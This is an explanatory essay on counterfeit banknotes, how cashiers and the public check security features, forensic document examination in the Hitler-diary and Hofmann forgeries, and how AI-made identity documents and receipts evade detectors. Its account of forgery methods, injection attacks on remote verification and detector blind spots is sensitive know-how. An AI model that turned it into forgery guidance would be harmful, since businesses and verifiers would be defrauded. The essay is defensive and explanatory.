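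The figures for 2004 to 2006 come from the Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006*, except for the 2004 rate, which is an estimate based on the number of counterfeits and the assumption that the stock of genuine notes grew by about 5% from 2004 to 2005, as it did from 2005 to 2006. The 2010 figures come from the Bank's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2020), and the 2014 rate comes from an affidavit by the Bank (2025). Later counts come from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency*. The 2024 rate comes from *Currency*, the Bank's review of its work that year. The 2025 rate is an estimate that assumes the number of genuine notes stayed about the same.

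### Did the new notes cause the fall?

The rate fell by more than half between 2004 and 2006, as the stronger notes replaced the old ones. There is good evidence that the new notes helped. Moxley and colleagues report that nearly three-quarters of the counterfeits detected in those years imitated older series. By the end of 2006, 87% of the notes in active circulation, excluding the newly upgraded $5, belonged to the new series. The old designs were more common earlier in the period, but even allowing for that, forgers seem to have preferred them.

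A new design alone was evidently not enough to prevent heavy counterfeiting. The $10 note of 2001 was new and was protected by the same police, courts and shops as the other notes, but its security features were weaker, and forgers copied it heavily within three years.

But under a strategy adopted in 2002, the Bank had also trained retailers, worked with police and prosecutors, and sped up the removal of old notes from circulation. In its annual report for 2006, it attributed the decline mainly to the new notes and to police breaking up counterfeiting operations. It added that courts had become less lenient and shops had improved their checks. Because these changes overlapped, their timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

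Police could noticeably reduce the national counterfeiting rate by closing one large workshop, even if the banknotes stayed the same. One operation in Windsor was responsible for about 70,000 counterfeit $100 notes by the end of 2019, more than all the counterfeits passed in Canada in 2010.

The causes also reinforce one another. A feature that an office printer cannot reproduce pushes a forger towards special equipment, more helpers and longer print runs, all of which leave evidence for the police. Shop staff can check notes more effectively when the notes have distinctive features, although later experiments found that many people ignore them. It therefore makes little sense to credit the notes with a precise share of the decline.

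The case for polymer is weaker. The counterfeiting rate had already fallen by more than 90% from its 2004 level before the first polymer note came out. The Bank of Canada had aimed for fewer than 100 ppm by 2009 and recorded 45. In 2014, after about three years of polymer, the rate was 36 ppm, almost the same as in 2010.

The number of counterfeits passed then fell by 74% in 2015, to 16,445. The police count of counterfeits made with toner, which includes seized notes, fell from 32,008 to 3,245 that year. Paper notes leave circulation gradually, so such a sudden drop looks more like the end of one or a few large operations, though the published counts do not identify the cause.

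Forgers moved from paper to polymer as the public did. The Bank of Canada's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian bank notes* shows that imitations of polymer designs rose from about 6,500 in 2016 to 28,400 in 2019, or from about 37% to 84% of the counterfeits found. Some of that increase was to be expected as genuine polymer notes became more common, and the overall rate in 2019 was only about 15 ppm. Polymer may have helped keep the rate low, but it did not cause the large fall in counterfeiting, which came before it.

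The number of counterfeits has since risen again. The number passed in Canada nearly doubled in 2025, and police seizures more than tripled, to 154,622. The RCMP told CCentral that the increase appeared to be continuing in 2026 (*Counterfeit currency indicates national trend*, 2026).

Counterfeiters' methods have changed too. In 2014 nearly all the counterfeits that police recorded came from office-type printing, and only 201 came from offset presses. In 2025 police recorded 121,438 from offset presses and 67,678 from ink-jet printers. This could mean that better notes had discouraged casual counterfeiters and left more of the work to professionals, as the 1993 committee would have predicted. However, the totals include seizures, so a few raids on large print shops can dominate them, and the ink-jet figure had risen sevenfold in a year.

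*RCMP warn of counterfeit $50 and $100 bills circulating in community* (2026), a police notice from Nanaimo, British Columbia, lists at least 17 reports in two months of high-quality fakes used at local businesses. The fakes were made of a plastic similar to that of genuine notes and had a holographic sticker in place of the embedded stripe. The sticker peeled off, and all the seized notes had the same serial number. A cashier who saw only one note and handled it briefly could miss the sticker and could not have noticed the repeated number.

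### Counting the failures

Banknotes regularly return from circulation. Shops deposit their takings, commercial banks send the notes on for sorting, and machines test them for properties that a cashier cannot see. A counterfeit that looked right at the till still has to pass a test that does not depend on its appearance. In Canada, retailers, banks, members of the public and the central bank's processing centre all send suspected counterfeits to a single police bureau for forensic examination.

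The central count includes notes that shops accepted by mistake, so an issuer, unlike a cashier, can tell whether counterfeits have become rarer or just better. Canada also counts counterfeits by denomination and series, so the Bank of Canada can tell which design is failing.

The count is still a minimum. According to the National Research Council's 2007 study, Federal Reserve machines catch the counterfeits that pass through Federal Reserve banks, but the total leaves out notes that people discover and quietly keep or throw away. About two-thirds of US currency by value was abroad, where passed counterfeits were harder to count. A copy good enough to get past the sensors would also go uncounted.

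The Cyprus Mail's *Euro banknotes remain highly secure as counterfeit rates drop* (2026) cites European Central Bank figures showing that 444,000 counterfeit euro notes were withdrawn in 2025, a fifth fewer than the year before. That is 14 ppm, one of the lowest rates since the currency began, down from 18 ppm in 2024, as reported by Currency News. The US figures in the 2007 study are much older: an estimated 5 ppm in 2002, and about $61 million in counterfeits passed worldwide in 2005, less than 0.01% of the value of the currency in circulation.

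Comparisons between currencies can mislead. The low US average is partly due to the large number of $1 notes, which few people bother to counterfeit. The rate for $100 notes was about 30 ppm. The same study put the Canadian rate at 1,000 ppm, citing a presentation by the banknote printer De La Rue, but the Bank of Canada's own figure for 2005 was 326 ppm. The 1,000 ppm figure is closer to the peak for the $10 note alone.

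### Replacing the design before it fails

Central banks also assume that every design will eventually fail. The 1993 committee advised treating each feature as having a finite lifetime, and gave microprinting as an example. Low-resolution copiers could not reproduce the tiny letters, but microprinting would protect less as machines printing 400 or 600 dots per inch became common. An outdated feature can still be worth keeping, because it stops counterfeiters with older equipment and because the public may reject genuine notes that lack it.

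The Bank of Canada had issued a new series about every 15 years, which was often enough for the 1954 notes. But good copies of the foil patch appeared in quantity after about 11 years, and good copies of the 2001 $10 note after about three. By 2008, forgers were also copying the striped $100 note, released in 2004, on a large scale. These few cases come from one country, but they suggest that 15 years had become too long to wait between series.

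The US Bureau of Engraving and Printing estimated that it normally took two to five years to go from choosing a new feature to issuing notes with it. If a feature lasts only three or four years, an issuer that waits for a surge in counterfeiting before starting work may go without a replacement for most of the time the new feature is expected to last.

The committee compared two policies. Under a reactive policy, the issuer waits until counterfeiting is high and then makes a drastic change. By then everyone agrees that the change is necessary and funding is easy to get, but the public has already lost some confidence in its notes. Under a proactive policy, the issuer adds features before counterfeiting rises. This keeps the rate low, but the issuer has to pay for protection against a threat that still looks small, which was Canada's difficulty in the 1990s. The committee also suggested including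 some visible features without announcing them, so that the issuer could reveal them once forgers had learned to copy the others.

Frequent redesigns are expensive. Developing the first polymer series cost the Bank of Canada close to $20 million, and banks, shops and the vending and gaming industries spent an estimated $100 million adapting their machines. A polymer note cost 23 cents to make, compared with 10 cents for the paper note it replaced, although it lasted at least 3.5 times as long. If designs change too often, people also lose track of what a genuine note looks like, which makes forgery easier.

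Canada's next note is a $20 due in early 2027. According to the Bank of Canada's *The vertical $20 bank note* (2026), it has a purple stripe with images that move when the holder tilts the note. In his September speech *Unveiling Canada's new $20 bank note*, the Bank's governor, Macklem (2026), said staff would test the note in cash-handling machines and familiarise shops and police with its features before its release. A new $5 note will follow, and the Bank's *Annual Report 2025* says work has begun on security features for the $50 and $100. The Bank was already designing the new $20 in 2024, when the counterfeiting rate was 9 ppm, less than a third of the Bank's 30 ppm target.

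## How well do people use the security features made for them?

The moving images on Canada's new $20 note will protect a shop only if the cashier tilts the note and knows what should move. Much of the evidence on how people check banknotes comes from Frank van der Horst, a researcher at the Dutch central bank. He and his colleagues asked members of the public, cashiers and specialists to tell genuine euro notes from counterfeits, most of which had already fooled somebody. People did fairly well when told to look for fakes and allowed to handle the notes, but they seldom check notes in everyday life.

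### What the public knows

Van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes (2021), in *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features*, cite a Dutch survey in which 69% of people knew that euro notes have a watermark, but only 6% knew what it shows. The hologram was the next best-known feature, at 39%, and 2% could recall the emerald number, a green figure that changes colour when the holder tilts the note. Van der Horst, de Heij and colleagues, in *Perception of public security features on euro banknotes*, give similar figures for earlier years, when 70% knew of the watermark and 2% knew what it shows. Someone who knows only that a note should have a watermark can reject a note without one, but will probably not notice that the picture is wrong.

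In the German-Dutch study of clean and dirty notes, van der Horst and colleagues also asked the consumers and cashiers which features they had checked. Consumers named between two and three on average, most often the watermark and the paper. Hit rates rose with the number of features checked, from under 80% to almost 100%. One likely reason is that forgers seldom imitate several features well on the same note. People who know many features may also have had more practice, so checking one more might not help a particular person.

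Older people checked fewer features and caught fewer counterfeits. The study's statistical model predicts that consumers aged 25 catch 89% of counterfeits and those aged 65 catch 72%.

### What a glance and a touch can reveal

Two field experiments in *Finding counterfeited banknotes* varied how long people had with each note and which senses they could use. Both used the same 40 genuine notes and 20 counterfeits, most of which forgers had made with a copier. In the first, 63 members of the public and 14 central-bank specialists saw the front of each note on a screen for half a second, one second or up to ten seconds. In the second, 30 members of the public and 10 specialists handled the notes. Half of the public group wore sleep masks and could only feel the notes, while the other half could also see them. Everyone did one round with about a second per note and another with up to ten seconds.

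The table gives the public's sensitivity (d′). The last column converts it into the share of notes a person would sort correctly if they were equally likely to misjudge a genuine note and a counterfeit. The score for viewing a note for one second comes from the 2021 paper by van der Horst and colleagues.

| What people could use | Sensitivity (d′) | Equivalent share sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
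| Touch only, about one second | 0.58 | 61% |
| Sight only, half a second | 0.86 | 67% |
| Sight only, one second | 1.05 | 70% |
| Sight and touch, about one second | about 1.8 | 82% |
| Sight and touch, up to ten seconds | about 2.4 | 88% |

When people saw a note on a screen for half a second, most thought they were guessing, yet they did clearly better than chance. Looking for longer made no reliable difference. People scored lowest when they could only touch the notes, contrary to the common belief that anyone can feel a fake at once. When they could both see and touch the notes, the public scored above 1.25 after only a second, and the psychologist Jane Raymond treats 1.25 as reasonably good. Extra time helped more when people could touch the notes, perhaps because a finger has to move across paper to feel fine texture. Specialists did much better than the public in both experiments,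 which suggests that training could help.

The jump from 1.05 to 1.8 probably exaggerates the value of touch. Nobody could tilt the notes on the screen or hold them up to the light, so people who handled real notes also had more to see. Only 15 members of the public took part in each of the two handling conditions. An earlier Canadian test separated sight from touch more cleanly by putting notes in plastic sleeves for the sight-only condition. Its participants detected 87% by sight, 74% by touch and 92% with both.

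### Judging by what seems unfamiliar

In the German-Dutch study, people mistook genuine notes for counterfeits most often when the notes were brand new (14.7%, against 6.5% overall). Among the other genuine notes, the dirtier ones were mistaken more often. People seem to have compared each note with the moderately worn ones they usually handle, and distrusted notes that were much cleaner or much dirtier.

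Van der Horst and colleagues watched the tests and thought that the feel of the new notes caused most of these mistakes. But raised ink is thickest on new notes, because handling wears it down, so people checking for it should have found new notes especially easy to accept. The rejections suggest that people were reacting to an unusual feel without knowing what a genuine note should feel like.

About 7% of consumers made a similar mistake by using the signature to check notes, although it isn't a security feature. Euro notes carry the signature of whoever was president of the European Central Bank at the time, and the test notes had three different signatures. People who relied on the signature often became very confused when they noticed the difference.

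In 2016 interviews, van der Horst and colleagues found the same problem with features designed to be noticed. They gave 34 people cards that each showed a single feature, either genuine or one of three imitations of different quality, and asked them to sort the cards without any instruction. Participants said that the genuine emerald number on the new €5 note was too shiny to be real. They did best with the foil stripe on the newer notes, rejecting 97 of 102 imitations (a 95% hit rate), but 14 of the 34 also rejected the genuine stripe (a 41% false-alarm rate). The sample was small, and a feature is harder to judge when the rest of the note is missing.

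In *Four Nations Cognitive Research*, Raymond, Dodgson and colleagues propose an explanation based on work for a group of central banks that includes the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada. In their model, the brain predicts how a note will look and feel before the person receives it. If the note differs from the prediction, a suspicion signal follows within half a second, and the person then inspects the note more closely. Otherwise the person accepts it without a closer look.

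If this is right, people will inspect an unusual genuine note but not a counterfeit that resembles the notes in their wallet, so in effect they are still looking for flaws. What people have learned to expect also matters. Raymond and colleagues warn that someone who remembers a foil only as "shiny" will accept any shiny foil, whereas someone who expects one image to turn into another has a test that is much harder for a forger to pass.

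In an eye-tracking study of more than 160 people from the same programme, participants were more often right if they looked at the main security feature within about half a second. Those who looked elsewhere, especially at the portrait, did worse. People who already knew the notes well may have been more likely to look in the right place, so the result doesn't show how much others would improve if they were directed to look there.

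### Directing attention

In their 2021 study, van der Horst and colleagues tried to redirect people's attention. They had 422 Dutch participants judge images of notes that appeared for one second each. Half of the images were counterfeits, which the researchers had made by replacing either the hologram or the emerald number on a genuine note with a copy from a real counterfeit. On most images they drew a pink frame around one of these two places, and told participants that the frame had nothing to do with whether the note was genuine.

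People caught slightly more counterfeits when the frame surrounded the false feature than when it surrounded the genuine one. A frame can therefore help or mislead, depending on which feature the forger copied badly. An issuer cannot know that in advance, so it would have to frame every feature, which the study did not test.

Without a frame, sensitivity was only 0.39, equivalent to sorting 58% of notes correctly, and people who had handled cash at work did no better than the rest. A second group of 66 psychology students, who could look for as long as they liked, reached 1.73. The extra time may not explain the whole difference, because the students may have been better at the task anyway.

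Before each block, the researchers also told participants that a third, half or two-thirds of the notes would be counterfeit, although the true share was always half. When participants expected more counterfeits, they caught more but also rejected more genuine notes. Sensitivity did not reliably change in the main group, but it improved among the students, so a warning may sometimes improve checking as well as increase suspicion.

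Practice had a clearer benefit. Participants in the German-Dutch study worked through five stacks of 40 notes. In the sets with dirtier notes, the hit rate rose by about 19 percentage points from the first stack to the last, and false alarms fell. People who had checked notes in the previous six months started about ten points ahead of the others, but this lead shrank as the others gained experience. Seeing a few counterfeits seems to have taught people what to look for, which a warning about how many there are cannot do.

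### Why people rarely look

Those learning effects also mean the study's average hit rates are probably too high for someone who comes across their first counterfeit in a shop. Many of the German consumers were also visitors to central-bank events, who may have been more interested in money than most people. Above all, everyone knew there were counterfeits to find. Counterfeits made up between 10% and 50% of the notes in van der Horst's experiments, compared with roughly 0.003% in real life, where their rarity makes them easier to miss.

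*Strategic Eye Movements are Used to Support Object Authentication* (Raymond and Jones, 2019) came somewhat closer to normal conditions. Twenty-six British adults viewed 35 £5 notes, only two of which were counterfeit, and the first counterfeit came after 20 genuine notes. Participants rejected 65% of the counterfeits and 14.5% of the genuine notes, and they were more likely to catch the second counterfeit than the first. They could not touch the notes, which would have made the task harder than in a shop, but they were still looking for fakes.

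In a Dutch survey, 70% of respondents said they had not deliberately checked a banknote in the previous five years. De Nederlandsche Bank's *A Counterfeit banknote can be recognised in a second* (2020) explains that people tend to check when they have had a bad experience before, when they buy from a private seller, or when a note feels strange. They generally trust cash machines and the change they get in shops.

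They also have little to gain from checking. The central bank does not reimburse people for counterfeits, so the person who discovers one usually bears the loss. The Bank of Canada tells anyone who suspects a note after a transaction to give it to the police, who will return it only if it is real. Someone who accepts the same note and never checks it can spend it in good faith and lose nothing.

Checking a note before accepting it protects the checker, but the average saving is tiny. If 14 of every million €50 notes offered to a shop are counterfeit, in line with the latest euro rate, even a perfect check would save only 0.07 cents per note. Two seconds of a cashier's time at €15 an hour cost about 0.8 cents, or 12 times as much. It makes sense for the shop to check only notes that seem suspicious, although closer checking would also protect later holders and make counterfeiting less profitable.

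Refusing a note can also be awkward because the customer may take it as an accusation. The Bank of Canada reminds shops that the person holding a counterfeit could be an innocent victim. A cashier who is only slightly suspicious may say nothing.

Security features are hard to copy, but a forger can leave them out if the person at the till won't check. In August 2020 Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, reported a marked rise in simplified counterfeits that did not imitate the security features at all, according to van der Horst and colleagues. In his doctoral thesis, *Factors affecting the probability of detecting a counterfeit banknote* (2022), van der Horst notes that the counterfeits recovered from circulation are seldom good imitations, yet somebody accepted each of them. The best copies may be missing from that evidence because nobody has found them, but the Reserve Bank of Australia's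 *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* (2019) reports that successful copies of features such as microprinting and raised ink are rare.

As a remedy, the 2021 study suggests that central banks could put some counterfeits into circulation themselves and reward people who report them. Fakes would become less rare, and people would gain from finding one. The researchers leave open whether this would be legal.

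### What makes a feature usable

A practical security feature has to suit people who handle many notes and rarely receive a counterfeit. *Banknote design for retailers and public* (De Heij, 2010) estimates that a retailer receives about 120 notes a day, and recommends a check that takes less than two seconds and avoids a discussion with the customer. At 14 counterfeits per million notes, such a retailer would receive a counterfeit about every 600 days.

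People know the watermark best, but to see it a cashier has to hold the note up to the light in front of the customer. Checking raised print is quicker and less conspicuous, since the cashier can run a thumb over it while taking the note. In a Dutch field study, researchers posing as shoppers paid with altered genuine notes at 30 shops, and about half of the retailers checked the notes with their fingertips.

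People still need to know about the raised print to use it. In the 2016 interviews, participants accepted about half of the imitations of raised print on the older notes, often because they didn't know they were supposed to touch it. Cashiers in the German-Dutch study used raised print much more often than consumers did, and van der Horst and colleagues learned that some of the retail chains had trained their staff to use it.

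The experiments support pairing a texture that people feel as they take the note with a visible feature that catches their eye in the first half-second. A checker who misses a flaw in one may notice a flaw in the other. The visible effect also needs to be simple enough to remember, such as one picture changing into another, so that a cashier who tilts the note knows what to expect.

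## How do document examiners work when a forgery looks right?

A cashier has about two seconds to check a banknote, while a forensic document examiner may have weeks to check a single letter, with a laboratory and a chance to ask where the letter has been. The examiner still looks for flaws, but many of them can't be seen just by reading the page.

### Four checks

Examiners usually begin by comparing the questioned document with specimens known to be genuine. For handwriting, most follow a routine called ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification), described in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022). The examiner first studies each sample separately, under good light and magnification, to see whether it contains enough natural writing to be useful. The examiner then compares the samples side by side, records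 the similarities and differences, and weighs them. A second examiner checks the conclusion. Nobody writes a word the same way twice, so the examiner must know how much a writer normally varies before treating a difference as evidence. That takes several specimens, preferably containing the same words as the questioned document.

The examiner also identifies the paper, ink, glue and binding, and works out how the marks got onto the page and what has happened to them since.

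The examiner also asks whether the document could have existed at its claimed date. *The Pursuit of Fakery*, a press article on forgery, gives the example of a George Washington letter on wood-pulp paper, which nobody made until long after his death. The wording can fail the same test if it mentions an office or a law that did not yet exist. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a forger can write on old paper.

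Finally, the examiner traces who has held the document, and looks for records of it from before anyone tried to sell it.

Document examiners check features that a forger must get right separately, such as the handwriting, the glue, the age of the paper and the history of ownership. A single contradiction may be enough to expose a forgery. However, a document that passes every check may still have been forged by someone who knew what the examiners would test.

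### The Hitler diaries

On 22 April 1983 the West German magazine *Stern* announced that it had found Adolf Hitler's diaries. It had paid about 9.3 million marks for some 60 handwritten volumes. Its reporter Gerd Heidemann had bought them from Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia who had written them himself.

*Stern* had asked for handwriting opinions a year earlier, without telling the experts about the diaries. Henke, who was an archivist at the German Federal Archives, recalls in *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries* that two *Stern* journalists brought a few loose sheets there. The Archives sent four documents to a state police office, with genuine Hitler autographs from its own collection. In May 1982 the police concluded that the writing seemed to be Hitler's. A Swiss expert, Max Frei-Sulzer, and an American, Ordway Hilton, agreed. Frei-Sulzer wrote that there could be "no doubt",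 according to HuffPost.

The usual explanation is that the comparison specimens were forged too. *Stern* had given Frei-Sulzer and Hilton other papers by Kujau, so they could correctly find that one person had written everything and still name the wrong person. But this does not explain the mistake by the police, who had genuine specimens. The police had only four documents to judge, and because Hitler disliked writing by hand, there was little authentic handwriting to compare with a long diary.

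Other specialists rejected the handwriting. Kenneth Rendell, an American dealer in historical documents, enlarged words from two of the volumes and found that the capital letters E, H and K in one differed strikingly from Hitler's. Henke thought the imitation of the handwriting a masterpiece, but PBS quotes Rendell as calling the diaries "bad forgeries but a great hoax". A fuller comparison might have exposed the diaries early. By the spring of 1983, though, opinions on the handwriting were divided. The British writer David Irving first denounced the diaries, then changed his mind, partly because the later entries sloped downwards, as he expected from a sick man.

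The laboratory evidence was harder to dispute. The Archives had sent nine of the documents to the federal criminal police in July 1982. On 28 March 1983 the police expert told Henke and Heidemann that at least one sheet might contain a whitener unknown in Hitler's lifetime. He wanted to consult a paper chemist before deciding, but *Stern* published without waiting.

After a hostile press conference, *Stern* finally handed over whole volumes. Chemists found polyester thread in a binding and postwar chemicals in the glue on the labels, according to Time's *Hitler's Forged Diaries*. The same typewriter had produced all the labels, and the typing on a label dated 1943 showed no more key wear than the typing on one dated 1934.

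Henke and a colleague reached the same verdict by reading the diaries, working separately at first so that neither would influence the other. Kujau had taken much of his material from newspapers and from a collection of Hitler's speeches that Max Domarus published in 1962. Domarus put the crowd at a rally in Breslau at half a million, although more reliable reports put it at 130,000, and Kujau copied the larger number. He also misread a telegram in which Hitler congratulated a general on 50 years in the army, so in the diary the general congratulates Hitler, who was only 48, on that anniversary. Copied mistakes are better evidence of forgery than copied facts, since a real diary would contain the facts too.

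Some officials at the Interior Ministry did not think the historical errors were enough. The material tests were much harder to dispute, and on 6 May the government announced that the diaries were fake. But modern thread shows only the earliest date at which someone could have made a book. The president of the Archives guessed that the forger had worked around 1964, but Kujau was still producing volumes in the 1980s.

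*Stern* could also have found problems by tracing who had owned the diaries. Heidemann said that they came from a plane that crashed in April 1945. The crash was real, but nothing showed that the diaries had been on board, and Time's *Hitler's Diaries* reported that there was no known mention of Hitler keeping a diary. In 1981 a historian pointed out that a "Hitler" poem supplied by Kujau was by someone else. *Stern*'s publisher knew about this but kept buying the diaries after Kujau assured it that they came from a different source.

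### Mark Hofmann

Kujau used cheap modern notebooks and sprinkled tea on the pages. Mark Hofmann, a document dealer in Salt Lake City, was far more careful. In the early 1980s he sold forged papers about the early Mormon church and American history. He wrote on blank leaves from old books, mixed his own iron gall ink from historical recipes and aged it with chemicals. Examiners looking for materials that were too modern found none.

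His best-known forgery, the "salamander letter", carried the date 1830 and the name of Martin Harris, an early follower of the church's founder, Joseph Smith. Few specimens of Harris's handwriting survived, so examiners could learn little by comparing the letter with them. Rendell, who had recognised the Hitler diaries as fakes, examined the letter and found no sign of forgery.

Hofmann also forged a history of ownership. He printed a supposed copy of the "Oath of a Freeman", a lost Massachusetts sheet from the 1630s, and offered it to the Library of Congress for $1.5 million. To explain where he had got it, he planted a different forgery with the same title in a New York bookshop, bought it and kept the receipt.

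In October 1985, Hofmann killed two people with bombs while under pressure over debts and documents he could not deliver. Investigators then asked document examiners George Throckmorton and William Flynn to look at his papers again. Under a microscope, they saw that the ink's surface had cracked like a reptile's skin.

The cracks were weak evidence until the examiners knew whether genuine ink of that age also cracked. They studied hundreds of other documents from the period and found the cracking only on ones that Hofmann had handled. They also mixed ink from an old recipe, aged it artificially and produced similar cracks. Hofmann pleaded guilty in January 1987 to two murders and to theft by deception, and later described his methods to prosecutors.

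Examiners decided this case by studying how the documents were made, with help from the ownership records. Hofmann had chosen ingredients that suited the date, but he had not noticed that his ageing treatment cracked the ink. The cracks counted as evidence because examiners could compare them with a large set of genuine documents. If a quarter of those had shown the same cracks, the likelihood ratio would have been too low to establish forgery.

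### How often are handwriting examiners wrong?

We can learn little about examiners' ordinary error rate from famous forgeries. Hicklin and colleagues measured it in a study of 86 practising examiners, funded by the FBI Laboratory. They prepared 180 comparisons, 78 with samples by the same writer and 102 with samples by different writers, and assigned each examiner 100, including ten repeats. Each comparison paired one questioned sample with up to five samples from a known person. For the different-writer comparisons, they chose people whose handwriting looked alike.

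| Examiner's conclusion | Same writer | Different writers |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the known person | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably written by that person | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not written by that person | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Not written by that person | 1.1% | 29.6% |

Examiners were better at recognising a writer than at ruling one out. They gave a definite "not written" verdict on 30% of the samples written by someone else (the hit rate) and on 1.1% of those the writer had produced (the false-alarm rate). Counting "probably not" verdicts as well raises the two rates to 77% and 3.2%.

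Researchers have disputed how to count the "probably" answers. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argued that a wrong "probably written" can harm an innocent person as much as a wrong "written", and that the error rate should exclude cases with no conclusion. On that basis he put the rate of false matches at 8.2%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, corrected his figure to 9.3% but objected to merging answers that examiners deliberately keep separate. They also disputed his claim that jurors treat the two answers alike. The 3.1% figure applies to someone who acts only on definite conclusions, while a court that gives "probably" the same weight as a definite conclusion should expect a rate closer to 9%.

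Twins' handwriting was harder to tell apart. Examiners wrongly gave a definite "same writer" answer in 8.7% of comparisons between twins, against 2.5% for other pairs. Of the 48 examiners who compared samples from one pair of twins, 13 said that one person had definitely written both and 19 said that one person probably had. Counting repeat comparisons, examiners wrongly gave the definite answer for this pair 23 times, and in 19 of those they rated the comparison easy or very easy.

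Training mattered more than experience, which showed no clear link with accuracy. Examiners with at least two years of formal training gave definite answers 35% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. When they said the known writer had written the sample, they were right 95.2% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the others.

A second opinion should help considerably. When one examiner wrongly gave a definite "same writer" answer, another examiner judging the same samples repeated it only 7.9% of the time and said "probably the same writer" another 11.7% of the time. This benefit assumes the second examiner does not know the first one's answer, and Kukucka points out that such blind checks are rare.

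The study did not test deliberate forgery. As far as the researchers knew, everyone had written naturally, and the samples included no signatures. The 3.1% is therefore how often examiners confused two people who happened to write alike. Their error rate against someone like Kujau, who practised another man's handwriting, could be quite different. The examiners also worked from digital images instead of originals, could not ask for more specimens and had no colleague to verify their conclusions.

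### Keeping the story from the examiner

Before the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper judged the Hitler diaries, *Stern* showed him the volumes in a Swiss bank and told him, falsely, that chemical tests had dated the paper to before the war. He wondered who would forge 60 volumes when six would have been enough. He declared the diaries genuine but changed his mind within days.

Forensic scientists call this influence contextual bias, which occurs when information irrelevant to the task affects the examiner's judgment. In *Forensic Handwriting Examination and Human Factors* (2021), an expert group working with NIST, the US standards institute, says that laboratories must have a written procedure for managing this bias. One option is a context manager, a colleague who reads the whole case file and passes on only what the examiner needs.

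The group gives the example of a suicide note that the dead man's twin brother may have written. The police file describes the brother's debts, a large inheritance, his convictions for violence, and his DNA and fingerprint on the note. All of this may matter to a jury, but the handwriting examiner should receive only the note, writing samples from both brothers, confirmation that the samples date from about the same time, and the question of who wrote the note.

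The order of work also matters, because an examiner who begins with the suspect's writing may notice the features of the note that match it and overlook those that do not. NIST therefore advises studying the questioned writing first. Fingerprint examiners can follow this rule strictly by marking the useful features before they see a suspect's prints. Handwriting examiners cannot always know in advance which features will matter, so they could miss evidence if they were barred from returning to the questioned writing after seeing the suspect's.

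Little research directly examines contextual bias in handwriting examiners. An early study used trainees, and another used members of the public, so the group relied mostly on results from other forensic fields. It still recommended acting against bias at once. That seems reasonable when the information is plainly irrelevant, such as a confession. Other facts can bias the examiner but are also relevant. For instance, an illness that affects hand movement might explain a change in someone's writing, so the examiner needs to know about it.

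What information to withhold from an examiner also depends on the task. A handwriting examiner does not need a document's supposed history, but someone tracing its ownership needs all of it. *Stern* did almost the reverse when it gave its handwriting experts too few pages and its historian false assurances about the paper.

### Documents made by AI

Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, used several publicly available image models, including Stable Diffusion, Flux and Nano Banana, to generate pictures of identity documents, then inspected them as a document specialist would. The pictures looked broadly like identity documents but lacked the detail that real manufacturing leaves. A genuine card may combine polycarbonate, several kinds of printing, laser engraving and iridescent ink that looks grainy and glittery even in ordinary light.

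Vinogradov concludes that people may be overestimating the risk that AI forgeries will pass forensic examination. The study is qualitative and uses a few illustrative examples, and newer models may draw the missing textures better. The conclusion is most reliable where a checker can hold the card, because an image file has no raised surface or ink that glows under ultraviolet light. A forger who wants those features still has to manufacture them.

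Many banks and online services see only a photograph of a document. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) compares the evidence that different kinds of inspection preserve. Someone with the physical document can test its materials, feel its surface and put it under special lighting. A phone picture loses most of this evidence and adds blur, uneven light and compression, which can hide signs of tampering. Some documents also contain a chip, but many remote checks do not read it. The forger may not even need a card to photograph, because in what Das and colleagues call an injection attack, the forger bypasses the camera and feeds a false image into the verification system.

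A site called OnlyFake sold images of passports and driving licences for about $15 each, and its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000. Das and colleagues describe the documents as AI-generated, but Vinogradov suspects that the site mainly filled in ready-made templates and used AI, if at all, for parts such as portraits. Sample images from VerifTools, a similar service, contained traces of ordinary editing software. A detector that searches only for signs of AI generation could miss fakes made with templates or ordinary editing software.

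Automatic detectors also have trouble with AI-generated fakes. Das and colleagues tested publicly available models on synthetic identity cards of a kind the models had not been trained to recognise. At settings meant for security use, even the strongest model accepted more than 25% of the fakes as genuine.

Part of the difficulty seems to lie in documents themselves. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had the same AI models regenerate 545 photographs of documents, such as receipts, tickets and book pages, and 545 photographs of other subjects. They then tested six detectors, each set to wrongly flag 5% of real images. The detector that did best on documents caught 59% of the AI-made ones and 73% of the other AI-made pictures. Across all six, AUROC averaged about seven percentage points lower on documents.

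At those rates, a company that received 10,000 expense receipts, 100 of them AI-made, would catch 59 fakes and wrongly flag 495 genuine receipts. The detection rate also depends on how much of the image the AI has changed. For one image generator, the same detector caught 23% of documents at the lightest setting and 58% at the heaviest, which redrew almost the whole image.

Fu and colleagues found that the traces of AI generation were spread unevenly across a page, with little for detectors to use in large blank areas and more in dense text. Many detectors examine only a crop from the centre of an image, so they can miss the most useful part of a document. Training detectors on documents only partly closed the gap.

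## Which familiar signs have already stopped working for AI output?

People without a laboratory or detector usually judge a text by reading it. If it seems machine-made, they may distrust it. If it is well written, they may assume that the author was able or took care, and so that the work is good. Most readers are now poor at telling whether a machine wrote something, although people who often use AI writing tools seem to be much better at it. Good writing used to help readers pick out good work, but studies of research papers and job applications suggest that it now does so much less.

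### Telling AI text from human text

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies on how well people recognise AI-made content, includes a test in which 63 university lecturers read excerpts resembling German academic theses. They correctly identified 57% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 36% of the human ones as AI-written. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.5, slightly worse than that of members of the public judging banknotes they could only touch for a second. If AI had written 20 of 100 theses, a lecturer with these rates would flag about 40, including 29 written by students themselves.

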